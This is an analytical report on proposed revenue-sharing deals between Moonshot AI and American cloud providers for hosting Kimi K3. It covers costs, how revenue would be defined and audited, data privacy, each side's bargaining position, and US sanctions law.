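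*Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes running the model on a machine with eight chips, but Moonshot recommends serving it more efficiently on a "supernode" of 64 or more chips, linked so closely that they can work as one large machine. Spreading the model's experts across more chips leaves each chip with more memory for customers' requests, so the group can handle many more requests at once.

If each accelerator cost $4 an hour, running 64 of them for a 730-hour month would cost $186,880. Without a revenue share, the cloud would need to sell that much in tokens to cover the cost. With a 30% share, it would need to sell about $267,000, of which Moonshot would get $80,000. The cloud would then need 41 customers the size of the contract-review company instead of 29.

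The revenue a cloud needs rises in proportion to the hourly cost. With the revenue share, it would need about $200,000 a month at $3 an hour and about $400,000 at $6. A cloud that owns its chips may spend less on them than the market rent, but the rent is still a fair measure of cost if another customer would have paid it.

#### Busy and idle machines

The machines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, so the margin depends heavily on utilisation, the fraction of their capacity that customers use. The next table assumes that the 64 accelerators could produce $500,000 worth of tokens a month at full capacity.

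| Utilisation | Revenue | 30% to Moonshot | Cloud's result with no share | Cloud's result with the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $13,120 | −$46,880 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $75,000 | $63,120 | −$11,880 |
| 60% | $300,000 | $90,000 | $113,120 | $23,120 |
| 80% | $400,000 | $120,000 | $213,120 | $93,120 |

The revenue share raises break-even utilisation from 37% to 53%. At 50% utilisation, the cloud loses almost $12,000 while Moonshot collects $75,000, because Moonshot takes its share of revenue whether or not the cloud makes a profit. But a cloud that sold no K3 would owe nothing, which makes a revenue share safer for it than a large fixed fee.

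Clouds can keep their machines busier. Amazon can sell Flex capacity at quiet times, when an extra request costs little to serve. If it sold at half price, it would still keep 35% of the standard price after paying Moonshot's 30%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) also describes automatically sending requests to data centres in different regions, so that chips that are idle at night in one country can serve daytime customers in another.

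The $500,000 is an assumption, and a different figure would move the break-even point. A cloud would replace it by measuring how many tokens its own machines produce per dollar, as SemiAnalysis does for K3 on various chips.

#### A rough check from an earlier Kimi model

Amazon's price for Kimi K2.5 helps indicate whether K3 could support a 30% payment. Bedrock charges $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for K2.5 in most US regions, so a customer would pay $1,200 for the contract-review job. If Amazon isn't losing money at that price, it spends at most $1,200 to serve the job.

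K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, and K3 uses 104 billion. If costs rise in proportion, the same job on K3 would cost Amazon at most $3,900. At its standard price, Amazon would have $4,620 of its revenue left after paying Moonshot 30%, enough to cover that cost.

K3's price on Bedrock is 5.5 times K2.5's, but K3 needs only about 3.3 times as much computing per token, so its price seems to leave some room for a payment to Moonshot. This estimate is rough, because K3 needs nearly three times as much memory, so Amazon has to set aside more machines in advance and would lose more if demand were weak. Amazon could also be selling K2.5 at a loss to attract customers.

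### What would the 30% apply to?

The term "K3-related services" has no public definition, so the contract would have to define it. The table shows the price of the contract-review job calculated in several ways, using cloudprice.net's figures for Bedrock.

| How Amazon sells or counts the job | Customer pays | Moonshot's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tier | $6,600 | $1,980 |
| Priority tier | $11,556 | $3,467 |
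| Flex tier or batch processing | $3,300 | $990 |
| Standard tier, 80% of input cached | $4,200 | $1,260 |
| 25% discount, share of receipts | $4,950 | $1,485 |
| 25% discount, share of list price | $4,950 | $1,980 |
| Free credits, share of receipts | $0 | $0 |
| Free credits, share of list price | $0 | $1,980 |

#### Discounts and credits

Large customers often get a discount for promising to spend a certain amount with a cloud. With a 25% discount, the contract-review company would pay Amazon $4,950. Moonshot's 30% of the list price would still be $1,980, which is 40% of what Amazon received. In general, a share *s* of the list price is *s*/(1 − *d*) of receipts at a discount *d*. At a 50% discount, Moonshot would get 60% of what the customer paid.

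Using receipts avoids this problem, but the cloud could then choose how to divide a discount on a customer's whole bill. Suppose the company also buys $26,400 of storage and databases and gets $3,300 off the combined bill of $33,000. If Amazon spread the discount in proportion to list prices, K3 revenue would be $5,940 and Moonshot would get $1,782. If Amazon applied all of it to K3, Moonshot would get only $990. The contract could prevent this by requiring the proportional split.

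Free credits are an extreme form of discount. Clouds give them to start-ups hoping to win long-term customers, but Moonshot might not benefit if a start-up later switched to another model. Amazon could reasonably argue that it owes Moonshot nothing on revenue it never received, but Moonshot would have good reason to ask for a limit on how much K3 usage Amazon could give away.

#### Reserved capacity and cached tokens

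Some customers pay for capacity in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* says charges depend on token volume and on whether the customer has bought reserved capacity, called Provisioned Throughput. A company might pay $100,000 to reserve K3 capacity and then use only $60,000 worth of tokens at list price. A 30% share would give Moonshot $30,000 if it applied to the reservation fee, or $18,000 if it applied to the tokens used. The reservation fee seems the fairer measure, because the customer paid it to have K3 available.

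Caching lowers both the customer's bill and the cloud's computing costs. A coding assistant may send the same files with every request, so most of its input can come from the cache. K3 is the first open-weight model on Bedrock with explicit prompt caching, according to IT之家's *亚马逊 AWS 旗下 Bedrock 官宣接入 Kimi K3 模型* (2026), roughly "AWS's Bedrock announces the addition of Kimi K3". Explicit caching lets customers mark the text they want to reuse. If 80% of the input in the contract-review job came from the cache, the bill would fall to $4,200, ignoring the charge for storing text in the cache. Moonshot would get $720 less, but it would have little reason to object, since it gives its own customers a 90% discount on cached input.

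#### Fine-tuned versions and rented machines

The licence in Moonshot AI's K3 release also applies to "derivative works", so a cloud couldn't avoid an agreement by selling a fine-tuned version. It's unclear, though, which of the resulting fees would count as K3 revenue. For OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, Amazon charges $80 per hour of fine-tuning, $1.95 a month to store the result, and then a fee per token. If Amazon sold K3 the same way, Moonshot could argue that all three fees depend on its model. Amazon could answer that the first two pay for machines and storage.

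Rented machines raise a similar question, with more money at stake. At $4 per chip-hour, a customer would pay $23,360 a month for an eight-chip machine to run its own copy of K3. The cloud would owe Moonshot about $7,000 of that if rent counted as revenue from K3, and nothing if it didn't. Excluding rent would give the cloud a reason to steer heavy users towards renting. At Bedrock's standard prices, $23,360 would buy about 4.2 billion tokens in the same mix as the contract-review job, so renting would be cheaper for any customer using more than that each month, provided the machine could handle the volume.

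#### K3 inside the cloud's own products

cloudprice.net also has an entry for K3 in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. People who pay a flat monthly fee for such a product may use several models, and only part of the fee comes from K3. If a $20 subscription included K3 and K3 handled a tenth of the requests, Microsoft might count $2 as K3 revenue and owe 60 cents. But K3 might get the longest and hardest requests. Counting K3's tokens and valuing them at an agreed internal price would reflect this better, though Microsoft and Moonshot would then have to agree on the price.

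The cloud's customers also earn money from products they build on K3. If the cloud became a certified inference partner, Moonshot probably couldn't claim a share of that money, because the licence exempts certified partners' customers from its commercial conditions. According to AWS's documentation for Kimi K2.5, using the model through Bedrock counts as access through "Certified Inference Partners". If K3 has the same status there, Moonshot's only income from a Bedrock customer's product is its share of what the customer pays Amazon.

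#### A fee per token instead

A fixed fee for each token would settle many of these arguments. For example, Amazon could pay Moonshot $0.99 per million input tokens and $4.95 per million output tokens, which is 30% of Bedrock's standard prices. Discounts and free credits would then not change the fee. But $4.95 would be 60% of the Flex price for output, so Amazon would want a lower fee for cheaper tiers.

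The deal with Amazon may already work somewhat like this. Yicai and TMTPost reported usage-based payments, which could mean a fee per token, a percentage that changes with volume, or an ordinary revenue share described loosely.

### How could Moonshot check the count?

The cloud would calculate what it owed Moonshot, so every $100 of K3 sales it left out would save it $30. Deliberate fraud seems unlikely, because a listed company would risk far more than it could save. Mistakes and self-serving decisions about what counts as K3 revenue are more likely.

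Moonshot can't count the tokens itself. Some commercial software reports its usage to its maker, but K3's weights are only numbers, and the host chooses the program that runs them. Moonshot could offer its own metering program, but clouds would be reluctant to put outside software on machines that handle customers' text.

Moonshot published K3's tokenizer, the tool that divides text into tokens, so anyone can get the same count from the same text. But the final replies wouldn't be enough for an audit, because according to Kimi, K3 always reasons before it answers, and hosts normally charge for that reasoning as output.

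The cloud's invoices are a second record. If its K3 invoices for a month add up to $10 million and it reports $8 million to Moonshot, it has to explain the difference with refunds, taxes or unpaid bills. For the Fireworks version of K3 on Azure, Microsoft would have to supply the invoices and Fireworks the token records.

#### Reports and audits

A monthly report to Moonshot could list the number of input, cached and output tokens in each price tier, their value at list price, the discounts and credits, and the amount the cloud received. Moonshot could then recalculate the payment and look for sudden changes. If tokens jumped without a similar jump in revenue, for instance, the cloud might be giving large discounts.

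Moonshot would probably also want the right to have an independent accounting firm check the records behind such a report. The firm could choose a sample of customers, compare their invoices with the token records, and tell Moonshot only the size of any error. Moonshot could also buy K3 from the cloud through an ordinary account and ask the firm to confirm that the totals included those purchases.

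Software royalty contracts often require regular reports and allow audits. Music licensing has similar rules, some of them in US federal regulations. SoundExchange, which collects royalties from internet radio services for performers and record companies, can have an independent auditor examine a service once a year. SoundExchange pays for the audit unless the service has underpaid by 10% or more, in which case the service pays. This discourages careless reporting. Moonshot and a cloud could adopt the same rule, perhaps with a lower threshold, since 10% of a large cloud's payments could be a lot of money.

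An audit can't settle what counts as revenue. Spotify added audiobooks to its Premium subscription in late 2023, and in 2024 it began treating the package as a bundle, which lowered the royalties it owed songwriters and music publishers. The organisation that collects those royalties sued. The dispute was over how to classify the subscription, so counting the songs again would not have resolved it. A judge dismissed the original complaint in January 2025. Selling K3 inside a coding assistant could easily lead to a similar dispute, so the definition of revenue deserves more care than the audit clause.

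A minimum fee would make small errors in counting K3 revenue less important. If a cloud guaranteed Moonshot $1 million a year against a 30% share, Moonshot would get $1 million until annual K3 revenue passed about $3.3 million. But the cloud would take on more risk, because if K3 brought in only $2 million that year, it would pay Moonshot half of that revenue.

### Would Moonshot see customers' prompts?

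Moonshot needs only totals to collect its share, though an auditor may need to know how much each customer used and paid. Moonshot also sells K3 directly, so a list of the cloud's biggest K3 customers would help it approach them with a lower price. If only one company uses K3 in a region, even the regional total would reveal that company's figures. The cloud could avoid this by combining small regions before reporting them.

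Prompts and replies would be more valuable to Moonshot, because they would show where K3 fails and what customers want from it. But the clouds' published rules would make this data hard to get.

Amazon promises not to share customers' content with the developer of any model on Bedrock. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of the AWS post that makes this promise, also rules out using prompts and replies to train any model. IT之家 reported that K3 would have the same security boundary on Bedrock as closed models. To give Moonshot access to prompts, Amazon would have to make an exception to this promise, one of Bedrock's main selling points, for a developer in Beijing.

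Amazon can measure usage without breaking this promise. Its monitoring tools record the number of tokens in each Bedrock request separately from the text. Bedrock logs prompts and replies only if the customer turns logging on, and the customer stores those logs in its own account.

Microsoft similarly promises in its privacy documentation that the developers of models Azure sells directly cannot see customers' prompts and replies. The Fireworks version of K3 has different terms, which allow Microsoft and Fireworks to share data with each other but don't mention sending any to Moonshot. Google promises in its cloud terms not to train AI models on customers' data without their permission.

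Moonshot might still get some prompts if customers agreed. For example, a company that wanted K3 to get better at reading its engineering drawings could send Moonshot the requests it handled badly. This arrangement could be separate from the revenue-sharing contract, so a disagreement over data would not have to delay payment.

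## What did Moonshot and the clouds need from each other?

Moonshot needed computing power and a way to reach business customers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google could supply both. The clouds needed K3 less. It would help them keep customers who wanted something cheaper than the best American models, but they could offer other open-weight models instead, and they earned rent whenever a customer ran K3 on their machines. Moonshot's position improved in October, when it announced a much stronger model, and weakened again in November, when it lost access to chips it had planned to use.

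### K3's test results and the demand for it

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Among models anyone could already download, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, so K3 had no close open-weight rival for its first few weeks.

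K3 did well on the kind of work companies pay for. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional tasks, K3 scored 1,668, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600) and behind Fable 5 (1,760). It came first, with 53%, on a test of automating work in business software. But when K3 couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining, up from 39% for K2.6.

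Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers without telling them which model wrote which. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers on Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. K3's preliminary front-end rating was 1,679. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8.

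Quartz (2026) reported on 21 July that Moonshot's daily revenue had multiplied since the launch. Some American companies already used earlier Kimi models. The coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 agent with one, and DoorDash used K2.6 for its simpler work, according to Gordon.

Few of these customers could run K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators. This made K3 more valuable to hosts than a small model that customers could run in their own offices.

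### What Moonshot lacked

#### Computing power

Moonshot was short of chips well before K3. Soon after releasing K2.5 early in the year, it had to limit how many tokens API customers could use per minute. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) cited a Chinese report that some business customers had made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

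K3 made the shortage worse. Within three days of announcing it, when the model was getting the most attention, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a September report on Moonshot's plan to list its shares, explains that the company saved its capacity for existing paying users.

More money would not have solved the shortage, because US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, well above the $1 billion to $2 billion it had first sought, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in its title in Singapore dollars. In November Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the US announced a rule against such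 remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year. Moonshot may have wanted them for training rather than for serving customers, but either use would have eased the shortage.

A cloud that hosts K3 runs it on its own chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argued in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Moonshot had done this with its earlier models too, but the K2 licence did not let it charge large hosts for the right to sell them.

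#### Business customers

Reuters described the big clouds as the main route to business customers for large model developers like Moonshot. A bank or manufacturer that already buys from AWS has usually checked AWS's security and signed a contract. To buy directly from Moonshot, it would have to repeat both steps with a three-year-old company in Beijing, and some companies would refuse to send Moonshot any data.

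Moonshot had reason to look abroad for these customers. Its overseas revenue passed its Chinese revenue in February 2026, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. In China, its chat assistant had lost more than half its monthly users by the end of 2025, leaving about 9 million, as DeepSeek grew. After K3's launch, more than 70% of Moonshot's new users came from outside China. Many of them were probably individuals or small teams, and Moonshot would need different salespeople and contracts to win large companies.

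#### Revenue for a share listing

Moonshot also wanted fast-growing revenue to show investors before listing in Hong Kong. People familiar with the plans said in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) that the company thought it was the right time to list after its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June.

| Period | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation |
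|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No figure reported | About $4.3 billion |
| March 2026 | Over $100 million | No figure reported |
| April–May 2026 | $200 million (April) | Over $20 billion (May) |
| June–July 2026 | $300 million (June) | $35 billion (July) |
| August–October 2026 | Over $1 billion (August) | About $50 billion (October) |

Moonshot has not published its accounts, so these figures come from press reports and Sacra, which mostly cite unnamed sources. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to reach $2 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. It also names cloud providers as a possible new source of income.

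Annual recurring revenue can be much larger than what a company has earned. Z.ai, for example, claimed annual recurring revenue of $1.6 billion for August after earning about $142 million in the first half of the year. According to LatePost, AI companies use the term either for income that customers are expected to renew each year, such as subscriptions, or for a run rate based on all recent sales, as Anthropic does. Moonshot's definition isn't public.

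The definition affects what a cloud contract would be worth in a listing. A revenue share varies with token use, so it fits the second meaning better than the first. A guaranteed minimum payment would be easier to present as recurring, and Moonshot might have accepted a lower percentage to get one.

The listing could also have put Moonshot under time pressure. In early September, *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was considering raising up to $5 billion as soon as that year. A signed contract with Amazon or Microsoft would help Moonshot more before the share sale than after it, and the clouds had no similar deadline. Sacra later put the listing in the first quarter of 2027, which gave Moonshot a few more months.

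### What the clouds stood to gain

When K3 came out, businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Gordon reported. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, more than three times K3's $15. Some models use far more tokens than others for the same job, so Artificial Analysis measured the average cost per task in its index. The average was $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

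K3 was expensive for an open-weight model. The same measure gave $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cloud whose customers mainly wanted the lowest price had better choices. K3 suited customers who found those models too weak and Opus too expensive.

A cloud might still gain little from moving those customers to K3. Suppose a company spends $180 on Opus 4.8 through Bedrock. If Amazon's fee is the 16% that it and Google averaged on Claude in 2025, Amazon gets about $29. The same tasks on K3 would cost $94 at Moonshot's own prices. Amazon would pay Moonshot $28 of that at the 30% maximum. If computing cost 40% of the revenue, Amazon would keep the remaining $28.

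Amazon would therefore earn about the same from either model. But if customers chose K3 over Claude, it would lose any profit on the machines it rents to Anthropic for serving Claude. Amazon also benefits from Claude's growth because it owns about 15% of Anthropic. Google is in much the same position, with a slightly smaller stake, and K3 would also compete with its Gemini models. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and may now keep everything it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

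But if the customer would otherwise leave for a smaller host that sells K3, Amazon loses the Claude fee anyway. Selling K3 itself would then bring in an extra $28, and Amazon might keep the customer's storage and databases too. The value of a deal to each cloud therefore depended heavily on how many customers would leave without one. There is no public count, though customers could move to DigitalOcean or the hosts on OpenRouter.

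### What each side could do without a deal

#### Moonshot's alternatives

Moonshot could keep selling K3 directly. If computing costs 40% of revenue, Moonshot keeps $60 from a $100 direct sale, twice the $30 it would get from a $100 sale through a cloud. Some of the cloud's customers would otherwise have bought from Moonshot. With these figures, Moonshot would still earn more with a deal as long as fewer than half of the cloud's K3 sales replaced its own.

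The chip shortage makes a deal more attractive to Moonshot. It earns nothing from a company it has no capacity to serve, but it could earn $30 of every $100 that company spent on K3 through Bedrock. If an existing customer moved to Bedrock, Moonshot could use the freed capacity for someone on its waiting list. A developer with plenty of chips would have to worry more about losing direct customers.

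Moonshot could also rely on smaller hosts. Reuters' sources said some had already signed similar agreements, and Fireworks gave Moonshot a way to reach Azure customers without an agreement with Microsoft. These hosts have fewer large business customers and may find it harder to set aside machines for a model as big as K3. They are still a useful fallback, because Moonshot could wait for the big clouds to see how much the smaller hosts earned from K3.

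Moonshot would have limited leverage over a cloud by refusing to license K3, because its chances in an American court are doubtful. It could put more pressure on clouds by keeping its next model closed or giving its partners early access to it. But if it kept the model closed, Moonshot would lose the help from outside hosts that Chan described and would have to serve every customer with its own scarce chips.

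#### The clouds' alternatives

The clouds could offer another open-weight model instead of K3. In July the best alternatives were clearly weaker, but by the time Reuters reported the talks, a cloud that passed Z.ai's security review could sell GLM-5.3, which was as strong as K3.

The clouds could also keep renting machines to customers who ran K3 themselves, probably without owing Moonshot anything. A cloud could even earn something from customers who left to buy K3 from a smaller host, if that host rented the cloud's machines. But renting machines doesn't suit companies that need K3 only occasionally, so a cloud would lose those customers if it didn't offer managed hosting.

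Microsoft had the least urgent need for a direct agreement because its customers could already buy K3 through Fireworks on their Azure bill. An agreement would mainly give Microsoft more control over data and a larger share of the revenue. Amazon and Google had more to gain, since in August they offered K3 only for customers to deploy themselves. This fits Chinese reports in September that Amazon was the first of the three to agree to share revenue with Moonshot. Google is not known to have followed, perhaps partly because it has its own model, Gemini, to sell.

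Both Moonshot and the clouds lost something by waiting. Moonshot had been releasing a new model roughly every three months, with K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. If a negotiation took that long, most of K3's best selling period would be over before any cloud could offer it.

### How much cloud revenue would matter to Moonshot?

If Moonshot receives 30% of K3 sales, it will earn $300 million for every $1 billion the three clouds together sell. An extra $300 million a year would have doubled its annual recurring revenue in June. By August that revenue had passed $1 billion, and the clouds would have had to sell $3.3 billion of K3 a year to double it.

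The table shows how much K3 revenue the three clouds would have to generate each year for Moonshot's 30% share to equal a given fraction of its recurring revenue.

| Payment as a fraction of Moonshot's recurring revenue | At $300 million (June) | At $1 billion (August) | At $2 billion (year-end target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $333 million | $667 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $1.67 billion | $3.33 billion |
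| 100% | $1 billion | $3.33 billion | $6.67 billion |

At a 15% share, every sales figure in the table would double.

An extra 10% would be enough for investors to notice. At the August level, this would take $333 million of yearly K3 sales, or about 4,200 customers the size of the contract-review company in the previous section. That is about 15% of the $2.16 billion or so of Claude that Amazon and Google sold in 2025. Claude's cloud sales grew to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so K3 could reach $333 million if it appealed to a small part of that market. Sales of $3.3 billion look unlikely for one Chinese model in its first year, especially since K3's customers pay less for the same work.

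The clouds' payments would be worth more to Moonshot than the same amount of direct revenue, because the clouds would pay for the computing. If Moonshot keeps 60% of its direct revenue after paying for computing, it would need $167 million in direct sales to match $100 million from the clouds.

The payments could also raise Moonshot's share price. The October valuation was about 50 times August's recurring revenue. If investors valued cloud income at the same rate, $100 million a year would add $5 billion to the company's value. They might well use a lower multiple, because the income would depend on a few large customers and the US government could cut it off. Even half that multiple would add $2.5 billion, far more than the payments themselves. This gave Moonshot a reason to sign before listing, even at well below 30%.

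### How the balance moved after August

K3 lost its lead among open-weight models within days of the Reuters report, which helped the clouds. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and regained the lead when it released the weights in early November. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder by October, so K3 scored only 44, while K3.1 Pro scored 55. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this beat Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall, behind models including Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

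K3.1 Pro improved on K3 most in work with many steps. Franzen reported that when Artificial Analysis ran the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 67% and K3 scored 13%. A cloud that had decided in August to do without K3 now had a stronger reason to return to the talks. Microsoft added K3.1 Pro to its catalogue in early November.

Moonshot also needed the clouds' money less. Its recurring revenue more than tripled between June and August, and according to Sacra it closed its $50 billion round in October.

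But K3.1 Pro was harder for a cloud to sell at a profit. Moonshot cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. K3.1 Pro is only slightly larger than K3, so it should cost about the same per token to run. If computing cost 40% of K3's price, it would cost about 60% of K3.1 Pro's. After paying Moonshot 30%, a cloud charging Moonshot's price would keep $10 from $100 of sales, compared with $30 for K3. Microsoft charges 15% more than Moonshot for K3.1 Pro, which would recover some of the difference.

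Customers may not have saved a third either. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* calls the model "very verbose" because it used 150 million output tokens to complete the index, while comparable models typically used 87 million. The model cost $2.11 per task, but the tests had changed too much since July to compare this with K3's $0.94.

The clouds' bargaining position improved again in November. Moonshot lost the Indonesian chips just as it had a better model to sell, so it needed outside hosting more. Closed models were also improving. In early December K3.1 Pro still led open-weight models, but it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed ones on Artificial Analysis's index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind a closed American model.

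Moonshot probably still had a stronger bargaining position in December than in late August, when it was negotiating over a model that GLM-5.3 had just matched. It again had a clear lead among open-weight models, and two of the three clouds were reportedly or apparently hosting its models. Its next release could strengthen its position again, unless the contracts already cover later versions at a fixed percentage.

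## Could the US government stop such a deal?

The US government could probably stop an American cloud company from paying Moonshot, but it would find it much harder to stop Americans from running weights that Moonshot has already published. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have done either. Two senior officials had publicly targeted the company in July, a month before Reuters reported the talks.

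### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused the company on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to China Money Network (2026), Kratsios described a covert, industrial-scale operation to steal American technology.

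Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). US rules bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same week that Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation could face sanctions or placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence.

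Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation. But a model with a new architecture can still learn from another model's outputs, so this explanation doesn't rule out distillation. The chip accusation can't be checked against public records either, because Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

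China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations baseless in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between the release of American models and Chinese ones. This is a reasonable point about K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's outputs can't have shaped most of K3's training. They could still have helped in the last stage, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools.

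The other public evidence comes from Moonshot's competitors. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those totals combine all three companies and predate Fable 5 and K3. According to the Chinese business outlet Caixin, a longer Anthropic report published on 10 September accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing their own users' data. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

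Anthropic and OpenAI are in the best position to detect distillation, since they hold the records of who used their models. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and both companies would gain customers if Moonshot lost access to the American market. No independent investigation of the distillation claims is public.

The government doesn't need to prove such claims in court before it acts. In November the Commerce Department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place.

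### Why a contract is easier to block than a download

Most US economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. The president can't use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whether or not they are commercial and whatever form they take. Congress wrote this exception with books, films and recordings in mind, but a file of model weights might also count.

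Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit the use of downloaded open weights. According to Interconnected's summary of his reasoning, a court could treat the download as an exempt transfer of information rather than a service or other transaction that the government may control. Harrell does not oppose restrictions on Chinese technology in general, and *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) calls for a more systematic framework for dealing with Chinese software and connected devices.

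In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington applied the exception in a similar case, blocking the first Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads partly because the app carried informational materials. Weights are less obviously informational than videos, since few people could learn anything by reading them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is also unclear whether weights count as speech, so a ban on using them could face a constitutional challenge too.

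A revenue-sharing contract makes a cloud's use of K3 easier to regulate, as Interconnected argues ("With revenue comes regulability"). A cloud that signs the agreement K3's licence requires, and sends money to Beijing every month, is plainly doing business with a Chinese company.

Even if Moonshot were sanctioned, a cloud provider could argue that some payments to it were legal, because Treasury's rules for some sanctions programmes treat payments for existing information differently from payments for work not yet created. Amazon, for example, could say that its payments for K3 were royalties on a finished file, much like royalties on a book. Payments for engineering help, early access or future models would be harder to defend. Few large companies would want to test this argument in court over a deal with a sanctioned partner.

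### What each tool would do

The government has three main tools, which differ in whether they cover the payments, the hosting or both. The table applies each tool's general rules to a contract between Moonshot and a US cloud provider.

| Tool | What it forbids | Payments to Moonshot | Hosting K3 | A signed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings with the company or its property | Forbidden without a Treasury licence | Forbidden in practice under a contract; uncertain for freely downloaded copies | Frozen |
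| Entity List | Exports of US-controlled items to the company | Allowed | Allowed | Still valid, but some technical cooperation would need a licence |
| Commerce transaction rules | The particular technology deals that Commerce prohibits | Depends on the order | Depends on the order and the information exception | Ends or changes as the order requires |

#### Treasury sanctions

The harshest option is for the Treasury to add Moonshot to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans could then have almost no dealings with the company, and anyone in the United States who held its property would have to freeze it. If Amazon owed Moonshot $1 million when the sanctions began, it would have to put the money in a blocked bank account, where Moonshot couldn't collect it.

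If the US sanctioned Moonshot, Amazon would probably have to stop selling K3, because each new sale would create another debt to Moonshot. The Treasury often issues temporary licences that let companies wind down contracts, and one here would give customers time to switch models. Sanctions would also affect DigitalOcean and any other American host that has a contract with Moonshot. The version of K3 that Fireworks offers through Azure would be at risk too, even though Microsoft may have no contract with Moonshot for it.

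A company running its own free copy of K3 would be in a stronger position, since it pays Moonshot nothing and could rely on the information exception. A cloud provider that sold K3 without signing a deal could try the same defence, but it would breach Moonshot's licence.

The Treasury also has a milder list, which bars Americans from trading shares in certain companies linked to China's military or surveillance industries. Adding Moonshot to it would hurt the company's planned Hong Kong listing but wouldn't stop a cloud provider from paying for K3.

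#### The Entity List

Bessent's other threat, adding Moonshot to the Entity List, would affect a cloud deal less than it seems. The list restricts what Americans can send to a company, and a cloud that hosts K3 would mostly send Moonshot money. Under the usual terms, as in Megaspeed's entry, exporters need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and Commerce reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

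Moonshot is already barred from buying Nvidia's best chips. A listing would extend the ban to ordinary servers, software and technical information that American companies can now send it freely. A cloud provider could still run K3 on its own machines and pay Moonshot the revenue share. It could also send Moonshot monthly token totals, because sales figures are not controlled technology.

Joint engineering would be harder. If Amazon's staff found a faster way to run K3 on Amazon's chips, they might need a licence to share the details with Moonshot. Many companies also avoid listed partners altogether, so a cloud provider might leave the deal even if it could lawfully stay.

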